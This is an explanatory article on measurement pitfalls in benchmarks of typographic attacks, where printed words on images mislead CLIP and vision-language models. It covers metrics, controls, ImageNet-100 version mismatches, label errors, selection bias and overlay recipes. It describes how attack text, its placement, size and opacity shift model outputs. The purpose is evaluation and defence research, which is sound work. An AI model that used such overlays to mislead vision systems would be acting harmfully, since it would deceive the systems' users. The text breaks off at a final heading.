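# Confounds in synthetically altered images for robustness benchmarks, with typographic attacks as the main case

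## What is a synthetic intervention on an image, and what counts as a confound?

A synthetic intervention is a deliberate change to an image, made with software and meant to leave the rest of the image the same. To test an image model, researchers alter photographs from an existing dataset and compare the model's answers before and after. They might add fog or noise, swap the background, delete some pixels or print a word on the image. The original is the clean image, the changed version is the altered image, and the two form a pair.

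One such pair starts from a photograph of a clock next to a blank sticky note. In the altered image, the note carries the word "taxi", and the clock, light and camera angle are unchanged. In *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a collection of photographed attacks with synthetic counterparts, a model choosing between two labels for the clock with the "taxi" note gives 87.6% to "taxi" and 12.4% to "clock". This is a typographic attack, in which readable text placed in an image leads a model to report what is written instead of what is pictured. The added text is called the attack word and is usually the name of a wrong class.

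The word probably caused the error, but printing it also covered some pixels, added sharp edges and contrast, and may have involved compressing the file a second time. A confound is anything other than the factor under study that differs between the compared conditions and could produce the measured effect. Whether these side effects count as confounds depends on what the tester wants to know. Knowing how the model arrives at "taxi" helps explain why.

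### How CLIP classifies, and why it reads

Much of the work on typographic attacks concerns CLIP, a family of models from OpenAI. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and pieces of text into vectors of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image–caption pairs and adjusts both encoders to move each image's vector closer to the vector of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

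The same machinery can sort images into classes on which nobody trained it, which is known as zero-shot classification. The tester writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a clock", encodes the results, and picks the class whose text vector lies closest to the image vector. To get percentages, the software multiplies the similarities by a scale factor and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of them all. The scale factor comes out of training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. With a factor of 100 and some invented but realistic similarities, the clock pair might look like this:

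| Image | Similarity to "clock" | Similarity to "taxi" | Score for "clock" | Score for "taxi" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.27 | 0.20 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Altered | 0.24 | 0.26 | 11.9% | 88.1% |

In the altered row the scaled similarities are 24 and 26, so the probability of "taxi" is e², or about 7.4, times that of "clock". A gap of slightly under 0.02 between the unscaled similarities is enough to produce the 87.6% in the real example. The percentages therefore make the vector's movement look much larger than it is. The chosen label depends only on which similarity is larger, so if an image is already near the boundary between two classes, a shift of 0.01 or 0.02 from any source can change its label.

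The letters t-a-x-i pull an image towards the vector for "taxi" even though nobody set out to teach CLIP to read. CLIP probably learned this from its training captions. Web images include many posters, book covers and advertisements, and their captions often repeat the words printed on them. An encoder that maps the printed words to the same place as the caption will do well in training even if it represents nothing else in the picture.

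Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often captions repeat text shown in the image in LAION-2B, a public set of two billion image–caption pairs used to train open versions of CLIP. Text appears in 54.6% of the images. About 15% of all caption words also appear in the image, or 30% if near-matches are counted to allow for spelling mistakes by the text-detection software. OpenAI's own training set is a different one, and LAION's makers had filtered theirs with OpenAI's CLIP, which may have favoured pairs whose captions repeat the image's text. Lin and colleagues then trained new models on chosen subsets. Models trained only on images containing text were the best at matching rendered words but poor at nearly everything else. One such model, trained on 12 million pairs, correctly classified 12.9% of photographs on ImageNet, the standard dataset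 of 1,000 object classes. The same architecture trained on text-free images reached 40.9%. Because the researchers varied the data and kept the training setup fixed, this is good evidence that the models learn to read from the captions.

### The first typographic attacks

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021) introduced typographic attacks to the literature. It reported that single units inside CLIP respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words. One unit, for example, responds both to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs. Writing might therefore activate such a unit as effectively as the object itself. The team tested this by sticking handwritten labels on household items, which often changed the classification. OpenAI noted in its announcement of the work that the attack requires only pen and paper.

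Handwriting labels is slow, so the team also used a script to print the attack word eight times on each ImageNet photograph, always at the same eight arbitrary coordinates and in a consistent font. CLIP had correctly labelled one photograph as a chihuahua with a score of 17.5%, but after the attack it labelled it as "pizza" with a score of 83.7%. The most effective attack words succeeded on 97% of images while changing around 7% of the pixels. Some of the words did not spell the target class. "Trash" made CLIP classify 95.4% of images as waste containers, and "meow" made it classify 46.5% as Siamese cats, which is hard to explain by the look of the letters alone.

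Researchers are still studying typographic attacks. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) puts attack words on physical stickers to test household robots that rely on CLIP. Much current work concerns large vision-language models (LVLMs), which join a language model to an image encoder and answer questions about images in text. These models are good at reading text in images. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) found that six recent commercial models transcribed between 80.3% and 99.7% of sharply outlined phrases without a mistake, depending on the model and the prompt. A model that can read a word is not necessarily misled by it, so the effect of the attacks has to be measured separately.

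### What the tests measure

Suppose a test has *n* pairs. For pair *i*, let *cᵢ* be 1 if the model is correct on the clean image and 0 if it is wrong, and let *aᵢ* be the same for the altered image. The accuracy drop is the mean of the differences:

D = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ − aᵢ)

Each difference is 1 if the alteration made a correct answer wrong, −1 if it made a wrong answer correct, and 0 if correctness did not change. The average difference equals clean accuracy minus altered accuracy, but writing it pair by pair shows that new correct answers offset new errors.

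The other common measure is the attack success rate, the share of altered images on which the attack works. An untargeted rate counts any wrong answer as a success, while a targeted rate counts only answers that name the attack word or the class it stands for. Researchers also calculate the rate over different sets of images. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, kept only the 30,940 of 50,000 ImageNet photographs that their model had classified correctly beforehand, so that every later error would be due to the attack. Goh and colleagues used 1,000 images, 74.2% of which the model had classified correctly, and did not count an attack as successful if the image already had the target label.

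These choices change the numbers a good deal, even for the same model on the same images. For example, a model tested on 1,000 pairs might be right on both images in 700 cases, only on the clean image in 200, only on the altered image in 20, and on neither in 80. Its accuracy drop is 18 points, from 90% to 72%. The untargeted success rate is 28% over all 1,000 pairs and 22.2% over the 900 where the model got the clean image right. If 150 of the 200 answers that became wrong name the attack word, the targeted rate over those 900 is 16.7%.

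A targeted success also gives evidence about the cause of the error that an untargeted one doesn't. If the model chooses among 1,000 classes, damage alone should spread the errors for a chihuahua picture over other dogs and small animals, and there is no particular reason to expect "pizza". So when most of the errors name the attack word, the obvious explanation is that the model read it. This argument requires a long list of classes. In the clock example, the model could only choose between "clock" and "taxi", so every error names the attack word, whatever caused it.

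### What pairing removes and what it leaves in

Pairing each image with an altered copy solves a problem that most experimental sciences have to work around. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses aspirin as its basic example of an intervention. Nobody can observe the same headache both with and without the pill, so a medical trial has to compare groups of people and hope that they are alike. An image model can process the same photograph of a clock with and without added writing. The object, background and lighting are identical in both versions, so their contribution cancels. If we instead compared photographs that happen to contain writing with photographs that don't, those with writing might come from shops and the others from gardens, and the objects might be harder to recognise in one setting than in the other.

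Differences that the alteration itself introduces do not cancel, because they are present in every altered image and absent from every clean one. More images will not help, since even a million pairs would only give a very precise estimate of the combined effect of everything the script did. The precaution that Wang and colleagues took has the same limit. Dropping the images that the model had already got wrong makes it more credible that the overlay caused the remaining errors, but it can't show which property of the overlay was responsible.

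*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) uses the causal inference term "fat-hand" intervention for an action like this, which changes several variables at once. Its example is a better-paid job, which changes both a person's income and their length of employment. *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?* (2019) makes the general point that if an action W influences an outcome Y by routes other than through X, the effect of W is not the effect of X. Here W is running the script, X is the meaning of the word, and Y is the model's answer.

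*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) describes how an image is made using a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows lead from causes to effects. Concepts such as clocks sit in an environment of weather, lighting and other objects. A sensor records the scene, and a rendering step compresses or otherwise processes the recording to produce the final image. Fog is then an intervention on the environment, noise and blur are interventions on the sensor, and JPEG compression is an intervention on the rendering. The review leaves out attacks designed to fool a model, but it notes where they would enter the graph. A physical patch changes the environment, while a digital attack changes the finished image. On this reading, a handwritten "taxi" label is captured under the same light and through the same lens as the clock, while a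 digital text overlay bypasses both. If the script that adds the overlay then saves the result as a JPEG, it also intervenes on the rendering.

The graph also helps show why a side effect is not automatically a confound. Fog lowers contrast, but this does not confound a test of fog, because lower contrast is part of how fog does harm. In a test of whether a model reads, however, covered pixels are a confound, because they can affect the answer independently of the word's meaning. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, similarly argues that an intervention is well defined only relative to an effect of interest, which it must be a suitable means of identifying. The whole drop in accuracy measures how much a particular overlay reduces accuracy, but not how much of that reduction is due to reading.

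Answering that second question requires a control, a third version of the image that shares the side effects but lacks the feature under study (a blank note in place of a written one, for instance). The total drop is then the drop from the clean image to the control plus the drop from the control to the altered image. Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison, but by removing text instead of adding it. When they painted over the writing in web images, the average similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When they painted over patches whose shapes were borrowed from other images, it fell only to 0.326. So roughly a quarter of the fall might come from the painting-over, and the rest from the loss of the words. The split is rough because a borrowed patch can cover the main object or some of the text.

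### Three questions that a confound can spoil

The most basic question is whether an effect exists at all. Suppose the clean images come straight from the dataset, while the altered ones pass through a script that adds text, resizes them and re-saves them. If accuracy drops by one point, the re-saving may account for the whole drop, so the test gives no evidence that the text matters. Running the clean images through the same script without adding text would settle the question.

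More often the effect is clear but its cause is disputed. Re-saving a file won't lower accuracy by 30 points, but covering part of the object could account for some of the drop. *Less is More* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares two CLIP models, one trained on a dataset in which about 40% of the images contained text and the other trained without those images. Both were tested on the ImageNet evaluation set with the name of an easily confused class printed on every image. The first model's accuracy fell from 68.66% to 35.73%, a drop of 33 points, while the second's fell from 70.77% to 68.78%, a drop of 2. The printed text covered the same pixels and added the same edges for both models, so most of the 33-point drop must be due to the first model reading the text, unless the filtered training also made the second model much better at coping with obstructed objects, which seems unlikely.

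An effect can be real, and its cause correctly identified, and still not hold outside the test. Goh and colleagues report their 97% figure for images with eight copies of a word in one font at fixed positions, an arrangement unlikely to appear on a street. Their tests with handwritten labels suggest that the weakness carries over to real objects, but not at what rate. Drenkow and colleagues found the same gap in work on fog, noise and blur. Across the 53 studies they reviewed, researchers matched synthetic corruptions to real-world conditions only loosely, if at all.

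## How are image subsets chosen, and how can the choice distort the result?

Many tests of altered images use only part of ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class. The choice of images also determines which answers a model can give. It usually determines which words can be used in the attack too, since most attack words are class names.

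### Why researchers work with subsets

Researchers use subsets mainly to save computing time. *AIM* (2025), which is about making image classifiers easier to interpret, cites faster training and tuning as its reason for using ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 classes with about 128,000 training and 5,000 validation images. Work on defences multiplies the computation by evaluating the same images many times. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) protect CLIP by switching off some of its attention heads, the components that carry information between regions of an image. They rank the heads by how strongly each one attends to printed text, switch them off one after another, and measure accuracy on clean and attacked images at each step. This took about six and a half hours for one mid-sized model on the full ImageNet-100 training set, and would take nearly three days on ten times as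 many images.

A smaller list also makes it easier to avoid ambiguous class names. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms, and two classes can share a synonym. "Sand viper" is a name for both the hognose snake and the horned viper, so if a tester prints it on a picture of a hen, the target class is unclear. Other names, such as "boxer" (the dog) and "iron" (the appliance), are ambiguous in ordinary English. A hand-picked subset can leave out such classes, but a random one will include some.

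Random sampling is still the most neutral way to draw a subset, because it favours no type of object. Some designers choose classes for their difficulty instead. ImageWoof, which *AIM* also uses, consists of ten similar-looking dog breeds, so it is harder than a random ten-class subset.

### ImageNet-100 is several datasets

More than one subset of ImageNet is called "ImageNet-100", but researchers often use the name without saying which they mean. *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning* (2020) traces ImageNet-100's first use to Contrastive Multiview Coding (CMC), a method by Tian, Krishnan and Isola for learning image representations without labels. CMC's 100 classes are a random sample, and Hugging Face's *Class list for ImageNet-100* reproduces them. Of these, 44 are animals (including 19 domestic dog breeds), two are fungi, and the other 54 are mostly household objects, vehicles,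 clothing and food.

Hufe and colleagues used a different version that a user had uploaded to the data-sharing site Kaggle. Judging by the copy on Hugging Face, at least 73 of its 100 classes are animals, including many snakes, birds, spiders and crabs. It shares at least six classes with the CMC list (hognose snake, garter snake, garden spider, rock crab, lorikeet and American coot) and at most 33. For comparison, two independent random draws of 100 classes from 1,000 would share about ten.

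*Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses another version, taken from earlier work on spotting images that belong to none of the known classes. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) and *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) each print a different one. The list in *Class-Incremental Learning with CLIP* (2024) includes 32 consecutive ImageNet classes, from sidewinder to goose. Goose is the hundredth class in ImageNet's order, so this version may be the first hundred classes. That order puts related animals next to each other, so a consecutive block contains many similar classes.

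Subsets with the same class list can still differ in their images. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet-100* describes a copy of the CMC version with every photograph shrunk to 160 pixels on its shorter side. Many CLIP models take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so these photographs have to be enlarged. If the tester adds the text after enlarging them, the altered images differ from the clean ones in having sharp letters on a soft picture, a contrast that the full-size photographs would not have produced. The split names can also mislead. One Hugging Face copy of the Kaggle version has 117,000 training, 13,000 validation and 5,000 test images. These sizes suggest that its "validation" images came from ImageNet's training set and its "test" images are from ImageNet's validation set.

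Mixing the versions matters most when one paper uses both. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also defends CLIP by intervening on attention heads. Its attacked set, IN-100-Text, consists of the 5,000 validation images of the CMC version with text added by an image-editing model, but its clean accuracy is measured on the Kaggle version. One large model (ViT-H/14) scores 56.6% on IN-100-Text and 83.8% on the clean set. The 27.2-point gap is not an accuracy drop as defined earlier, because the two sets contain different photographs and mostly different classes. Part of the gap could come from a difference in difficulty between the classes. Hufe and colleagues used the Kaggle version for both measurements, so their figures for the same architecture, 83.74% clean and 54.08% attacked, give a paired drop of 29.7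 points.

The two defences' published gains on "ImageNet-100 with text" (21.3 points for Dyslexify on this architecture and 22.5 for the newer method) are not directly comparable, because the classes, the attack words and the way of adding text all differ. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by running Dyslexify on IN-100-Text, where it reaches 70.3% against 79.1% for their own method. Anyone who reports an ImageNet-100 score can prevent most of the confusion by publishing the list of class identifiers and naming the copy of the images they used.

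### The number of classes and how alike they are

In zero-shot classification, each class name added to the list could lie closer to the image than the true name does. A model's accuracy on a given set of photographs is therefore at least as high with 100 names as with all 1,000, so scores on a subset should not be compared with scores on full ImageNet. A shorter list can make the accuracy drop either larger or smaller. It raises clean accuracy, which leaves more accuracy to lose, but it also removes wrong answers that the model might have chosen for an altered image.

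Choosing a subset with many similar classes increases the errors caused by covered or degraded pixels much more than the errors caused by the model reading the attack word. Suppose an overlay lowers an image's similarity to its true class from 0.27 to 0.24. If the attack word's similarity rises to 0.26, the model errs whatever other classes are on the list. If the overlay doesn't raise the attack word's similarity, the model errs only if some other class scores above 0.24, most likely a closely related species.

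The two versions of ImageNet-100 differ a good deal in this respect. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorts ImageNet's classes into groups of similar ones. Matching three of its groups against the two lists gives these counts:

| Group of similar classes | Classes in ImageNet | On the CMC list | In the Kaggle version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes that are not green (plus one lizard) | 15 | 2 | at least 8 |
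| Small birds | 15 | 1 | at least 8 |
| Fowl and similar birds | 12 | 1 | at least 6 |

The CMC version includes a cluster of 19 dog breeds, but most of its classes have no close relative on the list. To measure how much similarity between classes contributes, a tester can score the same images again with all 1,000 names, or count confusions within a group of similar classes as correct and see how much the accuracy drop shrinks.

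### Second objects and wrong labels

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, found that more than a fifth of the images contain objects from more than one ImageNet class. An attack word can therefore correctly name an object in the photograph. The CMC list includes ambulance, moped, pickup truck and car wheel. If "car wheel" is written on a picture of an ambulance, a model that answers "car wheel" has named something that is in the picture.

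A randomly drawn word should rarely name a second object in the image. If a fifth of the images contained one other class from the list, and the tester drew each word from the 99 wrong names with equal probability, about one altered image in 500 would carry a word for something it really shows. The risk grows when designers pick words that suit the scene or that the model already scores highly, because those words are more likely to name objects that are present. Someone then needs to look at the images and confirm that the named object is absent. Second objects also lower clean accuracy, because a model that names the second object is marked wrong even when the image has no added text. Labels that list every object in the image would fix this.

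Wrong labels are more common than attack words that correctly describe the image. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that about 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. Luccioni and Rolnick, in *Bugs in the Data*, checked all 13,450 validation images from the 269 wild-animal classes with ecologists' help and found that 12% of the labels were wrong. In some classes, more than 90% were wrong. Many of the classes also overlapped or had no clear definition.

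A wrong label usually hides the effect of an attack. Take a bird photograph labelled as the wrong species. A model that recognises the bird gets no credit on the clean image, so it has nothing to lose on the altered one, and the pair adds zero to the accuracy drop. If a share *e* of the labels are wrong and the model never happens to give the wrong label, then

measured drop = (1 − e) × drop on correctly labelled images

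With *e* at 12%, a true drop of 25 points would be measured as 22. If the wild-animal classes in each version have the average error rate, they would contribute wrong labels on about 3% of the images in the CMC version and at least 9% in the Kaggle version. The same model could therefore appear slightly more robust on the Kaggle images only because more of their labels are wrong. This bias is small compared with the 20- or 30-point effects of typographic attacks, but it is as large as many of the differences between defences.

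Researchers are still cataloguing these problems. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2025), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, cover wrong labels, overlapping classes, duplicate images, and mismatches between the training and evaluation photographs. One source of mismatch is how the images were collected. According to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the training images came from several search engines, while nearly all the validation images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Relabelling a subset of 5,000 images by hand is feasible, but recomputing the drop without the classes known to be bad takes less work.

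### Text that was already there

A "clean" image is one the tester hasn't altered, but it may already contain text, such as a shop sign, a brand name or a photographer's watermark. Hufe and colleagues found watermarks and copyright tags in ImageNet-100. If the existing text names the object, it may be helping the model, and an overlay that covers it removes that help as well as adding a distraction.

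Many training images in ImageNet's carton class carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that classifiers trained on ImageNet had learned to associate this watermark with cartons. To measure the effect, they built ImageNet-W, which adds a similar semi-transparent watermark to the validation images of every class. Overall accuracy fell and predictions shifted towards "carton", while accuracy on actual cartons tended to rise. General damage to the images would explain the drop in overall accuracy, but not the improvement on cartons. The watermark also affected large models trained on other data.

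The classifiers had learned to associate the characters' visual pattern with the label "carton". They were not reading the characters as CLIP reads "taxi", because the characters do not spell "carton" in any language. This complicates the use of meaningless text as a control condition, since text that means nothing to the tester may still point a model to a particular class. The choice of subset can also hide the problem. The CMC list doesn't include cartons, so a model tested on it could never answer "carton" and reveal the shortcut. Its errors would go to other classes and look like the result of ordinary damage to the image.

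Testers can run text-detection software over the clean images and report results separately for those with and without text. Hufe and colleagues blurred every region where a detector found text in clean ImageNet-100 images, and this changed the accuracy of all five CLIP models by less than 0.3 points. On average, detectable text therefore contributes little to clean accuracy in the Kaggle version. There could still be a strong effect in a few classes, and a detector may miss faint watermarks. The Kaggle version's animals are also less likely to cause this problem, since few animals have their names printed on them, whereas bottles and ambulances often do.

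### Letting a model choose the images

Some designers, including Wang and colleagues, keep only the images that a model classified correctly before the attack. This is reasonable for studying one model, but it biases the results when the same test is used for several models.

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, are tested on 1,000 images. Both are reliably right on 600 and reliably wrong on 200. The other 200 are so close to a class boundary that any small change, such as re-saving the file, gives each model a 50% chance of being right. A tester applies an alteration whose only effect is this randomness, and keeps only the images whose clean versions A got right. That leaves the 600 that both models reliably get right and about 100 of the borderline ones.

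| | Clean, all images | Altered, all images | Clean, kept images | Altered, kept images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 100% | 92.9% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 92.9% | 92.9% |

Neither model loses accuracy over the full set of images. On the kept images, A appears to lose 7.1 points and B still loses none. This is because the kept images include A's lucky guesses, half of which fail when A is tested again. A close relative of A, such as the same architecture trained on the same data, would guess correctly on many of the same images, so it would also show part of the false drop and an inflated score on the clean images.

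Keeping only the images a model gets wrong biases the comparison the other way, against that model. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a 200-class test of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, had misclassified. ResNet-50 scores close to zero by construction. DenseNet-121, another network trained on ImageNet, gets only about 2%, which shows that the two models make many of the same mistakes. ImageNet-A is good evidence that such photographs exist and that related models share weaknesses, but it can't fairly rank ResNet-50 against a model that wasn't used to select the photographs.

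Using a model to choose the labels causes a similar problem, because related models will tend to agree with it. RIO-Bench, a test of LVLMs, uses CLIP to pick its correct answers. The simplest remedy for filtered images is to also report the drop over all the images. If the test needs a filter, a model outside the comparison can do the filtering. Designers can also test an unaltered but re-saved copy of each kept image. Any drop on those copies is due to the selection and the re-saving.

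### Regression to the mean and ImageNetV2

The false drop in the example is regression to the mean. When people select items for their high scores on a noisy measure, some of those scores were high by luck, so the same items score lower on average when measured again. The scores need not come from a model, and the best-known case in image classification involved human judgements.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* built a second ImageNet test set, now known as ImageNetV2, by following the original collection procedure as closely as possible. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original validation set, even though the researchers had tried to make the new images no harder than the originals. They showed images to paid annotators with a class name and recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of annotators who agreed that the class was present. They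 then chose new images so that their selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, pointed out that the share of annotators who recognise an image's class is a noisy measure when there are only a few annotators, and that matching on it leaves a bias if the two pools differ. Suppose 90% of people recognise the class in a clear image and 60% in a doubtful one, and that nine tenths of the original pool are clear but only half of the new candidates are. Among images that exactly eight of ten annotators accept, the average true recognition rate is then about 88% in the original pool and 78% in the new one, so the new images are harder even though the measured scores match.

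The team collected new annotations and corrected for this bias. They estimated that the original drop was 11.7 ± 1.0 points and that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of it remained unexplained after the correction. The way the images were selected accounted for about two thirds of what had looked like a failure to generalise.

A typographic test can also be biased when its designers select on a score and then report that same score. For example, they might try fifty attack words on 100 images, keep the word with the highest success rate, and report that rate. Some of that word's lead over the others will be luck. Designers can remove this bias by choosing the word on one set of images and measuring its success rate on another.

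### Tuning and testing on the same subset

If a defence is tuned on images that resemble the test images too closely, the gain may not extend to other images. Hufe and colleagues chose which heads to switch off using the training images of ImageNet-100 and an attacked version of them. One of their tests used validation images from the same 100 classes, with text added by the same procedure. Even if no photograph appears in both sets, the shared class names, attack words and style of text can help the defence.

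Their comparison with an older defence, Defense-Prefix, shows how such overlap can distort results. Defense-Prefix learns an extra token that goes before the class name in CLIP's text encoder. After training on the attacked ImageNet-100 images, it raised accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images by 1.9 points, though a defence against typographic attacks has no obvious reason to improve clean accuracy. It lowered clean accuracy on two datasets it had not been trained on, by 0.7 points for dishes of food and 3.4 points for aircraft models. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the token had picked up features useful for classifying ImageNet-100, which is consistent with these results.

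Dyslexify does better on this check. On attacked food pictures, whose classes played no part in choosing the heads, it gained 20 to 29 points depending on the model, about as much as on attacked ImageNet-100. It gained less on attacked aircraft pictures (3 to 16 points), but accuracy on clean aircraft pictures is also low. So shared classes probably account for little of Dyslexify's gain, although the food and aircraft tests still use Dyslexify's own method of adding text.

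The choice of images used to tune a defence can change its test score, even when none of those images are in the test set. Liu and colleagues repeated Dyslexify's search with 0.1% of ImageNet's training set, drawn from all 1,000 classes, instead of the full ImageNet-100 training set. For ViT-H/14, accuracy on a small set of photographed sticky-note attacks was 53.9%, compared with the 72.2% that Hufe and colleagues had reported. For ViT-g/14, it rose from 67.2% to 75.6%. A single published score for a defence therefore depends partly on the sample used to tune it, and repeating the search on several samples would show how much.

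A designer can completely separate the two roles of a subset by drawing a second subset that shares no classes with the first. *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations* (2021) did this in work on recovering information from distorted images. It trained on the CMC classes and tested whether the result transferred to another 100 random ImageNet classes, called ImageNet-100B.

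## How is text added to the images, and which settings change the measured effect?

Most typographic test sets come from a short script that prints a wrong class name on each photograph. Whoever writes the script has to choose the word and its size, colour and position. Some of these choices can change the accuracy drop as much as switching models would.

### The steps of a typical script

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, published a recipe that later work has reused. They needed altered images for PAINT, a method that trains CLIP further on attacked photographs and then takes a weighted average of the old and new model weights. With the details of their recipe filled in, the steps are:

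1. Resize the photograph so that its shorter side is 224 pixels, and cut out the central square of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of many CLIP models.
2. Draw the attack word at random from all class names except the correct one. PAINT's photographs come from SUN397, a dataset of 397 kinds of scene, so a picture of a raceway gets one of 396 other names.
3. Choose a font (Courier, Helvetica or Times), a size from 20 to 40 points, and one of eight colours.
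4. Choose a random position at which the whole word fits inside the square.
5. Draw the word, with a one-point outline in a second colour to make it stand out from the background.
6. Save the altered image. A careful designer also saves the clean image as it was after step 1, in the same file format, so that the two differ only in the text.

PAINT resizes the photograph before adding the word, so the letters are not shrunk or cropped afterward if the model takes 224-pixel images. A typical ImageNet photograph measures about 500 by 375 pixels. If the script printed the word on the full-size photograph, the later resizing would shrink the letters by 40%, and the crop would remove a quarter of the picture's width, including any text near the left or right edge.

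### Recipes in use

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, followed PAINT's recipe with slightly different fonts. They used it on ImageNet-100 to train their defence and on ten datasets to test it. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, instead copied the layout of Goh and colleagues, with the attack word at eight fixed places. They altered all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs this way to make ImageNet-T. Cao and colleagues used ImageNet-Atr to compare models trained with and without text in their images. The last two sets in the table are the attacked versions of ImageNet-100 that Hufe and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used.

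| Set | Photographs | Attack word | Look and position of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT's SUN397 | Training and test images of SUN397 | Random wrong label | Three fonts, 20–40 points, eight colours, outline; random position |
| Defense-Prefix | ImageNet-100 and ten test datasets | Random wrong label | As PAINT, with slightly different fonts |
| ImageNet-T | 50,000 ImageNet validation images | Random wrong label | One font; eight fixed coordinates |
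| ImageNet-Atr | 50,000 ImageNet validation images | The label that one CLIP model confuses most with the true one | One printed word; random position |
| ImageNet-100-Typo | ImageNet-100, Kaggle version | Wrong class name | Three fonts; random position |
| IN-100-Text | 5,000 ImageNet-100 images, CMC version | Wrong class name | Seven text styles, painted in by an image-editing model |

The same method of adding text can lower accuracy by very different amounts on different sets of photographs. Azuma and Matsui tested one CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on their ten datasets, and its average accuracy fell from 61.6% to 34.6% when text was added. Accuracy fell by 38 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, by 23 points on ImageNet, and by 8 points on aircraft models, where clean accuracy was only 19%. On the attacked satellite images the model scored 4.9%, about half of what it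 would get by guessing. Covering pixels can reduce a model to guessing but shouldn't push it well below chance, so the model must have given the printed name as its answer for many of the images.

### Size, opacity and colour

*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces TypoD, a dataset built to measure the settings one at a time. Its multiple-choice questions test large vision-language models on objects, their colours, their number, and everyday reasoning. Each question comes with a photograph on which a script has printed a wrong answer. The team made 49 altered versions of each of 1,570 images: five letter sizes from 3 to 15 pixels, five levels of opacity, 23 colours, and 16 positions on a four-by-four grid.

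More visible text misled the models more, but even text that is easy to overlook had an effect. On the object questions, 6-pixel letters lowered accuracy by 11% and text with 20% opacity lowered it by 16.6%, although the lowest opacity the paper lists is 25%. Text also did considerable harm whatever its colour or position.

Neither opacity nor colour determines by itself how visible a word is. Partly transparent text mixes with the picture behind it. If *a* is the opacity, from 0 to 1, then

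new pixel = a × text colour + (1 − a) × old pixel

so the text changes each pixel by a × (text colour − old pixel). Take a brightness scale from 0 for black to 255 for white. White text with 25% opacity raises a mid-grey pixel from 128 to about 160, a change of 32. Fully opaque white text on a pale sky with a brightness of 240 changes it by only 15. The nominally faint text therefore has twice the contrast of the nominally strong text. In a test that uses only white letters, classes often photographed against snow or sky may look robust simply because their attack words are hard to see. PAINT's outline is a simple protection against this.

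The nominal letter size can be just as misleading. On a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, 3-pixel letters shrink to less than 2 pixels when the image is resized to 224 pixels on its shorter side. Even the smallest bitmap fonts use about five pixels for the height of a capital letter, so this text is illegible. If it leaves accuracy unchanged, that is a result of the resizing and not evidence about whether the model ignores small print. A model with a larger input size also receives the same letters at a higher resolution, which can make it look more vulnerable than a model whose input is too small for the letters to be legible.

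After these trials, Cheng and colleagues fixed the setting they judged strongest: white, fully opaque 15-pixel text in the second row and second column of the grid. On the 1,570 images, this text lowered the average accuracy of two open LVLMs, LLaVA-v1.5 by 42.3 points and InstructBLIP by 27.1. Choosing a setting and measuring its effect on the same images exaggerates the effect, as the previous section explained. On a larger set of 20,000 images, LLaVA's drop was smaller, at 32.4 points, but InstructBLIP's was slightly larger, at 28.5.

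On the object questions alone, LLaVA's drop was 62.2 points with 500 images and 52.5 with 5,000. Choosing the text position that looked strongest on the 500 images probably explains only part of this difference. If 16 positions were equally strong, that choice would add less than 4 points to the drop on average. The rest of the difference has no obvious cause, since both sets of object photographs are random selections from ImageNet.

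The wording of the question also changes the measured effect. On the same 1,570 images, LLaVA's drop shrank from 42.3 points to 31.6 when the prompt told it to focus on visual aspects such as colours and shapes. The drop shrank to 19.7 points when the prompt also asked for a detailed description first, and to 18.2 when the model had to describe the image twice. Anyone comparing text settings therefore has to keep the question fixed.

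### Long names and short names

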